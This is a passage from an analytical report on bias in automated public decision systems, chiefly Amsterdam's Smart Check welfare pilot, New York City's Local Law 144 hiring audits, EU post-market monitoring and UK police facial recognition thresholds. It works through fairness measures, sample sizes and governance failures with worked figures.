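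Before Smart Check, a caseworker looked through every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted the Smart Check model to take over the caseworker's first screening and lead to fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified and no bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible, since people who receive too much must pay it back. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

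### The design and the people consulted

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and likely proxies for them, such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which calculates each input's contribution separately and adds them up, so that staff can see how each input affected an applicant's score. These contributions don't show whether an input is a proxy for nationality.

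An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, another investigated it, and someone from a different department made the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, met it twice more, and dropped some inputs, including age, in response to its comments. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, because only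 around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It said the experiment should stop, but the city went ahead.

### What the model learned from

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model therefore learned from people whom someone had already chosen to investigate, but it had to screen everyone who applied. Investigators had labelled more than half of the training cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. The first figure counts justified investigations and the second counts suspicions, but the gap still shows how unusual the training cases were.

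This tends to make scores too high. Suppose half of the training examples deserved investigation but only 7% of live applications do, and each kind of application looks the same in both settings. An application with a score of 0.56, if that score was accurate in training, would then have only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation in live use.

The labels also had problems. The city admitted that staff had to interpret what counted as worth investigating. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a University of Amsterdam lab that the city says it consulted, warned that historical data would carry over historical biases.

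### The choice of a fairness measure

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share across groups, meaning the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group. It reasoned that an unfounded investigation harms the person investigated, so groups should carry that burden equally. The city rejected the false discovery rate, which it considered too focused on the model's efficiency. An agency can also calculate the false positive share by checking only the people it flagged, whereas the false positive rate requires knowing how many of the others had done nothing wrong.

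Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the model.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures also reveal each group's base rate. The false positive share and the false positive rate count the same wrongly flagged people, but divide them by everyone in the group and by those who did not merit investigation. Dividing one by the other gives the share who did not merit it:

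- Non-Dutch: 17.68 ÷ 43.88 = 40.3%, so the base rate is 59.7%.
- Dutch: 13.70 ÷ 25.86 = 53.0%, so the base rate is 47.0%.

Because the base rates were so far apart, an imperfect model could not have equalised every measure. If the city had brought the false positive share to 15% in both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones. The model would have met the city's definition of fairness, but a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would have been more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one.

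Lighthouse Reports does not say which data these figures come from. The city had supplied results for the training and test data, for a trial on past applications and for the live pilot. The ratio of the two false positive shares, 1.29, matches the trial on past applications, in which non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But the base rates, around one half, look more like those in the training data. In either case, the base rates are weak evidence of how often welfare applicants in Amsterdam make mistakes, let alone commit fraud.

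### The first model and its correction

For that trial, the city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

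The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies seldom do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction from the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the model showed more bias against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers did.

The developers then reweighted the training data to weaken the link between non-Western nationality and meriting investigation. This nearly equalised the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The city did not try to correct any other disparity, and the one between men and women remained. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed scrutiny.

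Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Lighthouse Reports could not check this with the data it received, because the city supplied separate totals for sex, age, citizenship and parenthood, but not for combinations of them.

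### Whether reducing one disparity must worsen another

As side effects, reweighting substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate, and also the gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants. Lighthouse Reports compares this to whack-a-mole and says it is mathematically guaranteed that reducing bias under one definition will increase it under another.

The mathematics rules out exact equality on every measure, but a developer can still narrow several gaps at once. The table gives two examples, using the base rates calculated above. In one, the city cancels 15% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random. In the other, a different model flags 40% of each group, and 35% of its flags are wrong.

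| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | 15% of non-Dutch flags cancelled | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0 |

Cancelling flags narrows three gaps and widens none. It would be a poor policy, because it treats people differently by nationality and misses some justified cases, but any model's operator could do it. The different model narrows all four gaps. It would have to find more of the justified cases among Dutch applicants than the first model did, and only testing could show whether the city's data allowed that. The harm to parents was not inevitable either, since the developers might have avoided it by including parenthood in the correction.

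### The live pilot

By spring 2023 the city was confident enough to announce the model in the register. It said there that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, judged applications better than staff did and would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. When the city last changed the entry, in September 2025, it still listed these as advantages but marked the model as out of use.

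The pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications, according to Lighthouse Reports. Its results contradicted all three claims. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be justified. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, a disparity the city had not looked for.

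The team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. But Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that the team could not say for certain that it wasn't discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

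### What the results cannot explain

Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the rise in investigations to a threshold that was too low for a population with far fewer justified cases than the training data. It argues that the city could easily have raised the threshold. But the low threshold does not by itself explain why the errors moved to different groups.

Chance may account for some of the shift, and Lighthouse Reports gives the 22% gap without a margin of error. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 88 of 800 women and 72 of 800 men. A model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least this large in about one pilot in five. With twice as many wrong flags in the same ratio, it would do so in about one in twenty.

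The reversal could also result from how bias was measured. The false positive share is the share of people flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate. In the published figures for the first model, flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often, but non-Dutch applicants had a higher false positive share because the model flagged so many more of them. If reweighting or a change in who applied made the two groups' flag rates similar, and flags on Dutch applicants were still wrong more often, Dutch applicants would have the higher share. Testing this would require the pilot's flag rates and false discovery rates by nationality.

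The city staff who checked the flags may also have judged groups differently. The city counted a flag as wrong when these staff decided that the application did not merit investigation. If they gave women or Dutch nationals the benefit of the doubt more often, the model would appear to make more mistakes about those groups.

Accounts of the pilot also disagree about whether it compared the model directly with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced manual screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register supports the second account, since it describes staff checking applications after the model had labelled them. If the second account is right, the finding that the model was no better than caseworkers relies on caseworkers' results from an earlier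 period.

The city's records add some uncertainty. When the city reran its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not reproduce its original split into training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report. Lighthouse found the results substantively the same and saw no sign that anyone had altered them.

### Back to the caseworkers

When the city stopped the pilot, it returned to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept, because the city had abandoned one biased process for another without having to defend the choice. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard and pointed out that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city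 promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

In an October 2023 reply to the local audit office, Amsterdam's executive had conceded that such bias is at least as hard to detect in people as in an algorithm (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). The office had judged that the city's rules for managing algorithms dealt adequately with 49 of 61 relevant risks. But it also found that the executive was not making the difficult, and in its view political, decisions about whether to use certain algorithms at all. According to Bagchi's *AVG Onderzoek* (2025), a report for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Smart Check prompted this finding.

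The elected city council had little say either. It learned of the project in March 2023, years after work began. The executive accepted the audit office's advice to decide on the fairness of algorithms itself, and said it would have to approve high-risk ones in future.

### Rotterdam and France

Rotterdam used a welfare model from 2017 to 2021 with far fewer precautions. It ranked the city's roughly 30,000 recipients using 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year, the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people. Lighthouse Reports tested the model by changing one characteristic at a time in the training records. Recording everyone as a woman produced 1.25 times as many high-risk scores as recording everyone as a man. Recording everyone's Dutch as poor produced about 2.2 times as many as recording it as good.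 Lighthouse Reports did not have the outcomes of investigations, so it could not compare error rates between groups.

Rotterdam's code contained a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had never used it. The city said, however, that similar internal assessments had found bias, that it changed the inputs four times, and that it suspended the model because it could not remove the bias. *Gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found too few safeguards against biased results and no evaluation of whether algorithms outperformed older methods. The model was only 50% better at finding violations than choosing people at random.

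France's benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. Campaigners have taken the agency to court, claiming the model discriminates against people with low incomes or disabilities.

Amsterdam therefore needed only months and about 1,600 applications to find the kind of problem that persisted in Rotterdam for years. The cities differed in too many ways for this to prove that Amsterdam's precautions were the reason. But without measurements by group, Amsterdam would have had no figures on which to base its decision to stop.

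### The disagreement over the lesson

De Zwart argues that the project discredits the idea that developers can engineer fairness, because the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still went ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. The pilot supports part of his argument, since the model passed its tests before release and then failed on real applicants. It is weaker evidence that nobody could build a fair model, because the city attempted only one correction, aimed at one trait, and left the threshold too low. The model also did no better than caseworkers at finding justified cases, so it would have missed one of its main goals even with no gap between groups.

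De Koning viewed the city's approach more favourably. He said the city had set out to see whether the model would succeed, without assuming that it must. On this view, the precautions worked because a flawed model never went into general use. Most of the credit, however, belongs to the pilot and to an official willing to end it. The principles helped by setting in advance what the city would measure, but nearly 1,600 applicants still went through a screening with real consequences.

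Members of the Participation Council thought the city should not have automated the task at all. Their reasons included the low rate of fraud, but that is a reason to investigate fewer people whatever the method, and the city hoped the model would help it do so. Henk Kroon, who assists beneficiaries at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would hide behind the system, and other advocates worried that its errors would be harder to correct. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, also objected to what she saw as the city's distrust of welfare recipients, which better software would not remove. When a reporter pointed out that the manual process discriminated too, she replied that the council had always said so.

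That objection would apply even to a perfectly fair and accurate model, so the pilot's failure does not settle it. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, has since ruled out using AI to evaluate applicants. De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

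## Monitoring and audits after release

An organisation can notice a disparity in a running system only if it records results by group and has something to compare them with. It also needs a threshold at which a gap becomes a concern, and someone who must act when a gap exceeds it. Amsterdam's pilot had most of these. Rotterdam had a script for comparing groups but never ran it.

The choice of comparison determines what monitoring can find. Comparing two groups can reveal a gap between them, and comparing this month with last year can reveal a change over time, which may have happened because different people now apply.

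### How many cases it takes to detect a gap

Selection rates differ by chance even when a system treats two groups alike. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap (5% significance) and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size when there is one (80% power). For two groups of equal size with true selection rates p₁ and p₂, this requires roughly:

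people needed in each group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from the 5% significance level and 80% power. With rates of 58% and 46.4%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4923 ÷ 0.01346, or about 290 people in each group. The last column below shows how long an organisation would wait if it received 100 applications a month from each group.

| True selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed in each group | Wait |
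|---|---|---|---|
| 58% and 46.4% | 0.80 | 290 | 3 months |
| 58% and 52.2% | 0.90 | 1,150 | 1 year |
| 5% and 4% | 0.80 | 6,700 | 5½ years |

The first and last rows have the same impact ratio, but the last requires more than 20 times as many people. Agencies that look for fraud usually need the larger sample because they flag only a small share of claimants.

Detecting a gap takes longer when the group is small. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, detecting the gap in the first row takes about 150 of its members, and so about 7,400 applicants. Detecting the gap in the last row takes about 155,000 applicants. The average position in the pymetrics study attracted 2,400 applications, which would include only 48 people from such a group. An employer could then reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more. Combining several jobs provides more people, but pooled figures can hide disparities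 in individual jobs, as they did at pymetrics.

Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. An employer that tests each month's new applications for gaps between groups at 5% significance has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if its tool is fair. It can require stronger evidence before acting, but it will then take longer to notice a real gap.

### When nobody recorded who the applicants are

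These calculations assume that the organisation knows each person's group. Many don't, and the usual remedies introduce errors of their own.

A voluntary survey misses the people who decline to answer, and they may have fared differently from those who answer. Suppose a tool selects 46 of the 100 applicants from group B. If 30 of those 46 answer the survey, but only 27 of the 54 rejected applicants do, the measured selection rate is 30 out of 57, or 53%, instead of 46%. An employer that surveys applicants only at the interview stage will have no answers from anyone the tool screened out.

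An organisation can also infer people's groups from names, addresses or photographs. Random errors in the inference make a gap between groups look smaller. If the method labels 80% of each of two equally large groups correctly, true selection rates of 58% and 46.4% appear as 55.7% and 48.7%. The impact ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.87, and detecting the gap takes about 800 people per group instead of 290.

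Mistakes in inferring race can also exaggerate a gap in selection rates. Suppose a tool selects 58% of white applicants, 58% of Black applicants whose names don't suggest their race, and 40% of Black applicants whose names do. If half of the Black applicants have such names, the true gap is 9 percentage points. An auditor who inferred race from names would count the other half as white and find a gap of 18 points.

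### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software. *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor that tests a hiring or promotion tool for disparate impact. Employers may use such a tool only if the tool has been audited within the past year. They must post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

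The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's consumer and worker protection department requires auditors to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two. The first audit may use artificial test data or other employers' records. Once an employer has enough results of its own, later audits must use them, which makes the law a form of monitoring.

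The law sets no threshold, however, and the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers need not take any specific action if an audit seems to show disparate impact, though other discrimination laws still apply. The guidance also exempts tools that search a CV database for people to contact, so a recommender like the one at Jobindex would need no audit. It prohibits auditors from inferring anyone's race or sex. That avoids the errors described above, but auditors must leave out everyone who did not disclose these details and report only how many there were.

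For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, but few employers set their threshold at the median. In the earlier example of two groups with the same average score but different spreads, this test would miss the gap that appears at a higher threshold.

Auditors may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The department's examples show why a percentage is a poor cut-off. In one, with 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 of 17. The auditor could leave that ratio out, though the published summary would still have to give the group's size and selection rate. In the other, with 168 applicants, the auditor must include the ratio for four Pacific Islander men because they make up more than 2% of the data. Three of them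 scored above the median, giving a ratio of 1.00, but if only two had, the ratio would have been 0.67.

### The search for published audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

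These figures are not a compliance rate. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how they describe their decisions. Outsiders who find no audit therefore cannot tell whether an employer broke the law, has no covered tool, or hid the report, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

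The audits that employers did publish looked favourable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors had omitted another 20% of ratios because the groups were small, and most of these ratios were for Indigenous people.

### What was in the audits

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits of particular tools and positions, and 53% of these audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' earlier finding of nine low ratios, because a report contains dozens of ratios, and the nine could be spread over most of the 13 distinct reports they examined.

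The 53% is also not the share of tools that discriminate, because each ratio compares a group with whichever group did best, and small groups produce low ratios by chance. Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants at random, and each of the 14 combinations of sex and race has 50 applicants. The highest selection rate among the combinations would typically be about 62% and the lowest about 38%, a ratio of 0.61. The law does not require auditors to report whether a gap is statistically significant.

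Missing data cast doubt on the favourable ratios too. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the others. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

lowest possible selection rate = known selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

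highest possible selection rate = (known selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

For example, suppose a tool selected 46 of 100 known members of a group, and the group membership of another 50 applicants is unknown. The group's true selection rate could be from 31% to 64%. If the best-performing group's rate is 50%, the reported impact ratio is 0.92, but the true ratio could be from 0.61 to 1.28.

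By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the unknown applicants were divided among groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by also publishing the selection rate of people who did not disclose their group, which the law does not require.

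An employer may rely on an audit that pools results from many users of a tool, including results for other kinds of jobs, if the employer contributes its own records or has never used the tool before. As a result, readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Audits of the vendor HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses. In 62% of audits, the researchers could not identify the job for which the employer used the tool.

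About 16% of the audit reports used test data, some of it meaningless. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another's data gave every group the same selection rate. An audit based on such data can satisfy the law without measuring how the tool affects real applicants.

### The Comptroller's audit and enforcement in 2026

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, some of which may involve the same company. The violations concerned matters such as the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the auditors and where companies had posted the results. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review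 does not cover employers that published none.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells audits under the law and conducted the audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found the repeated HireVue results.

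The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

The department has since become more active overall. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took over as commissioner in early 2026, and the mayor expanded the department's budget and staff. In February, according to the law firm Littler, the department warned some 56,000 employers about sick leave and said it would compare their workers' use of leave with national data. It has no comparable data on who uses hiring software. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described enforcement of Local Law 144 as quiet. Levine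 emphasised enforcing existing laws against AI companies in a speech that autumn, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

### Why so few employers published audits

One explanation is that employers can decide for themselves that the law does not cover them. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' questions, 23 said it did not apply to them. They may have been right, since the law does not cover an employer that gives a tool's score no more weight than an interview. Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it.

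Employers may also fear what an audit would reveal. Publishing a low impact ratio could help a plaintiff or a federal investigator, and a lawsuit could cost more than the city's fines, which are at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Employers had some reason to worry, since Burrows writes that the EEOC had begun applying existing civil rights law to hiring technology while she chaired it. In interviews for a related study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. They also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market had ratios below 0.8. Some employers published low ratios anyway, and more than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained one.

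When enforcement is weak, an employer that doubts whether the law applies, or dislikes its audit results, risks little by publishing nothing. Applicants can't easily complain about a tool they don't know exists. The Comptroller's findings support this explanation most directly, but they don't show how many of the employers that published no audit should have done so.

Some employers avoided the law by giving up the tools, Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). At the time, about 25 companies had filed audits and the city had taken no enforcement action. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. The law therefore affected some hiring without producing an audit. Whether applicants benefited depends on whether the recruiters who replaced the software were less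 biased than it was, which nobody was required to measure.

The city could distinguish between these explanations by asking vendors for their client lists and inspecting a random sample of those clients. Waiting to see whether employers publish more audits will be less informative, because federal regulators have become less interested in disparate impact just as the city has promised stricter enforcement, and either change could encourage employers to publish.

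Illinois and Connecticut have different rules from New York. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the use of AI in employment decisions when it has a discriminatory effect. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires disclosure but no audit. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, it also lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing. This could give employers a legal reason to measure bias, which New York's law gives them a reason to avoid.

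### The EU's duty to monitor after sale

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk uses, this one will not apply to hiring tools until 2 December 2027.

| | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
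| Who must monitor | Employer, through an independent auditor | Provider, partly with data from deployers |
| How often | Every year | Throughout the system's life |
| Measure of bias | Impact ratios by sex, race and combinations | None specified |
| Threshold for concern | None | None specified |
| Who must act on the result | Nobody | Provider, if the system no longer meets the Act's requirements |
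| Publication | Summary on the employer's website | No general duty to publish results |

The European approach makes it harder for employers to exempt themselves, because a tool's intended purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. A provider can combine records from many employers, which gives it more data on small groups but can hide disparities in particular jobs. However, the provider depends on its clients to report what happened to applicants, and it is checking its own product. Outsiders will have less opportunity to check its work. Researchers discovered the random scores and repeated results in New York only because employers had to publish their audits.

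## Stopping or changing a system that is already running

New York's audits can reveal a disparity without obliging anyone to act on it. What that inaction costs depends on how many decisions the system makes:

people wrongly affected = decisions per day × excess error rate × days until the system is changed

The excess error rate is the share of decisions the system gets wrong minus the share its replacement would get wrong. Suppose this rate is 1%, and an organisation needs results from 20,000 decisions to detect it.

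| | Local office | National system |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 20 | 10,000 |
| Days until the organisation can detect the problem | 1,000 | 2 |
| People wrongly affected by then | 200 | 200 |
| People added by a further 90 days of delay | 18 | 9,000 |

Volume doesn't affect the third row, because detection takes a certain number of decisions regardless of how quickly they are made, but it greatly affects the last row. In a high-volume system, most of the avoidable harm therefore occurs after someone could have known about the problem. The formula assumes that each decision concerns a different person and that the error rate is constant, although a feedback loop could raise it.

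Whether an organisation switches a system off, raises a threshold or returns to an earlier version, it needs some preparation:

- A trigger set in advance, such as a false positive rate above 1% for any group in two successive checks. Otherwise, people who benefit from the system can decide what counts as too much bias after seeing the result.
- A person with the authority to act, who preferably does not depend on the system's output.
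- A fallback process, with enough staff and a known error rate.
- Redress for past cases, which requires records of whom the system affected and how.

### The UK police database

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs. Software from the company Cognitec scores each photograph for similarity and lists those above a threshold. A trained operator and an investigating officer then check the list. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database.

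The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The researchers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups. In 3,914 searches, the database contained no photograph of the volunteer, so any result above the threshold was a false match.

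| Threshold | Right person found, if in the database | False match, Black volunteers | False match, Asian volunteers | False match, white volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

The groups in the table refer to the people in the search pictures. A false match harms a different person, usually from the same group, whose custody photograph looks similar.

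At a setting of 0.80, the software returned a false match in 9.9% of searches for Black women and 0.1% of those for white women, which is the source of reports that the rate was almost 100 times higher for Black women. The ratio is a poor guide to how much harm a setting does. At 0.70 it falls below five (71.6% against 14.9%), but the gap grows from about 10 percentage points to 57. Ratios based on the 0.04% rate for white volunteers are also imprecise, because the margin of error is as large as the rate itself, though the difference between the groups is statistically clear.

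Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would lose 16 correct matches in every 1,000 searches for people in the database. It would prevent 49 false matches in every 1,000 searches for Black people who are not in it. At 0.85, there was no statistically significant gap in false matches between groups. Raising the threshold further to 0.90 would lose another 55 correct matches and prevent only six more false matches for Black people. It would also create a gap in correct matches, because at 0.90 the software found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers.

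The laboratory also recalculated the results assuming police search for the same mix of people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, white men made up 29% of the top-ranked false matches and Asian men 27%, although the arrest figures contain more than nine times as many white men. The actual shares will differ because the real database does not have equal numbers from each group. The laboratory notes that the choice of whom to search for can affect this balance more than bias in the algorithm does.

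### A higher threshold, for one month

*Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, states that the Home Office received draft findings in March 2024 and that its ministers first learned of the bias that October. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, draws on internal documents and reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Their national council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced it, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

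At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have left about 10,500 more searches without a possible match. These figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, a stricter threshold lost few correct matches, but the test used clear, well-framed pictures. Stills from security cameras are often blurred, which can lower the score even for the right person. The police may therefore have lost many good leads, or the old threshold may have been producing mostly bad ones. To find out, the council could have checked a sample of the lost matches against the outcomes of those cases. It could also have kept the lower threshold only for serious crimes.

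Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable responsible for the database, defended the reversal as the best way to protect the public from dangerous people, DESIblitz reported. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

The Home Office published the test in December 2025 with a *Summary* (2025). The *Summary* said that at the threshold police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if they are in the database, and is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office has refused to disclose that threshold, but in the laboratory's results only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach 99%, and at all of those the false match rates differ widely between groups. The Home Office said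 that trained people had always checked every match, that police had reissued their guidance, and that it had bought a new algorithm and requested an inspection.

According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. But two elected police and crime commissioners, speaking for their association, the APCC, said police had used the technology without adequate safeguards.

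The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, did not hear about the facial recognition bias until the week before its own statement, about 20 months after the Home Office learned of it. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The ICO can order an organisation to stop processing personal data, but it could not consider doing so over a bias it did not know about.

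In a later answer, Jones said that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the council, and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it. That chief constable therefore had the authority to act, and did so quickly. But the council represents the forces that wanted more leads, and no outside body had set a binding limit on it.

### What changed in 2026

On 8 January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for a burglary committed about 100 miles from where he was at the time. Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that facial recognition software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage, and that officers held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police wrote to him that bias in the technology may have caused the arrest. The force denied racial profiling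 because officers had compared the images themselves, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, but those officers had made the same mistake as the software. Choudhury is claiming damages for false imprisonment and breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

The police inspectorate published its findings in November. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that heavy reliance on matches had led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article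 by a company that sells such software, adds that police did not always log their searches. Without a log, nobody can trace the people affected by a false match, so they can get redress only if they find out for themselves, as Choudhury did after making a complaint.

CaraComp also cites the inspectorate's figure of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. These searches may cover more than the national database, so the 74% is not strictly comparable with the 56% in 2024, but it gives no sign that forces went back to a strict threshold.

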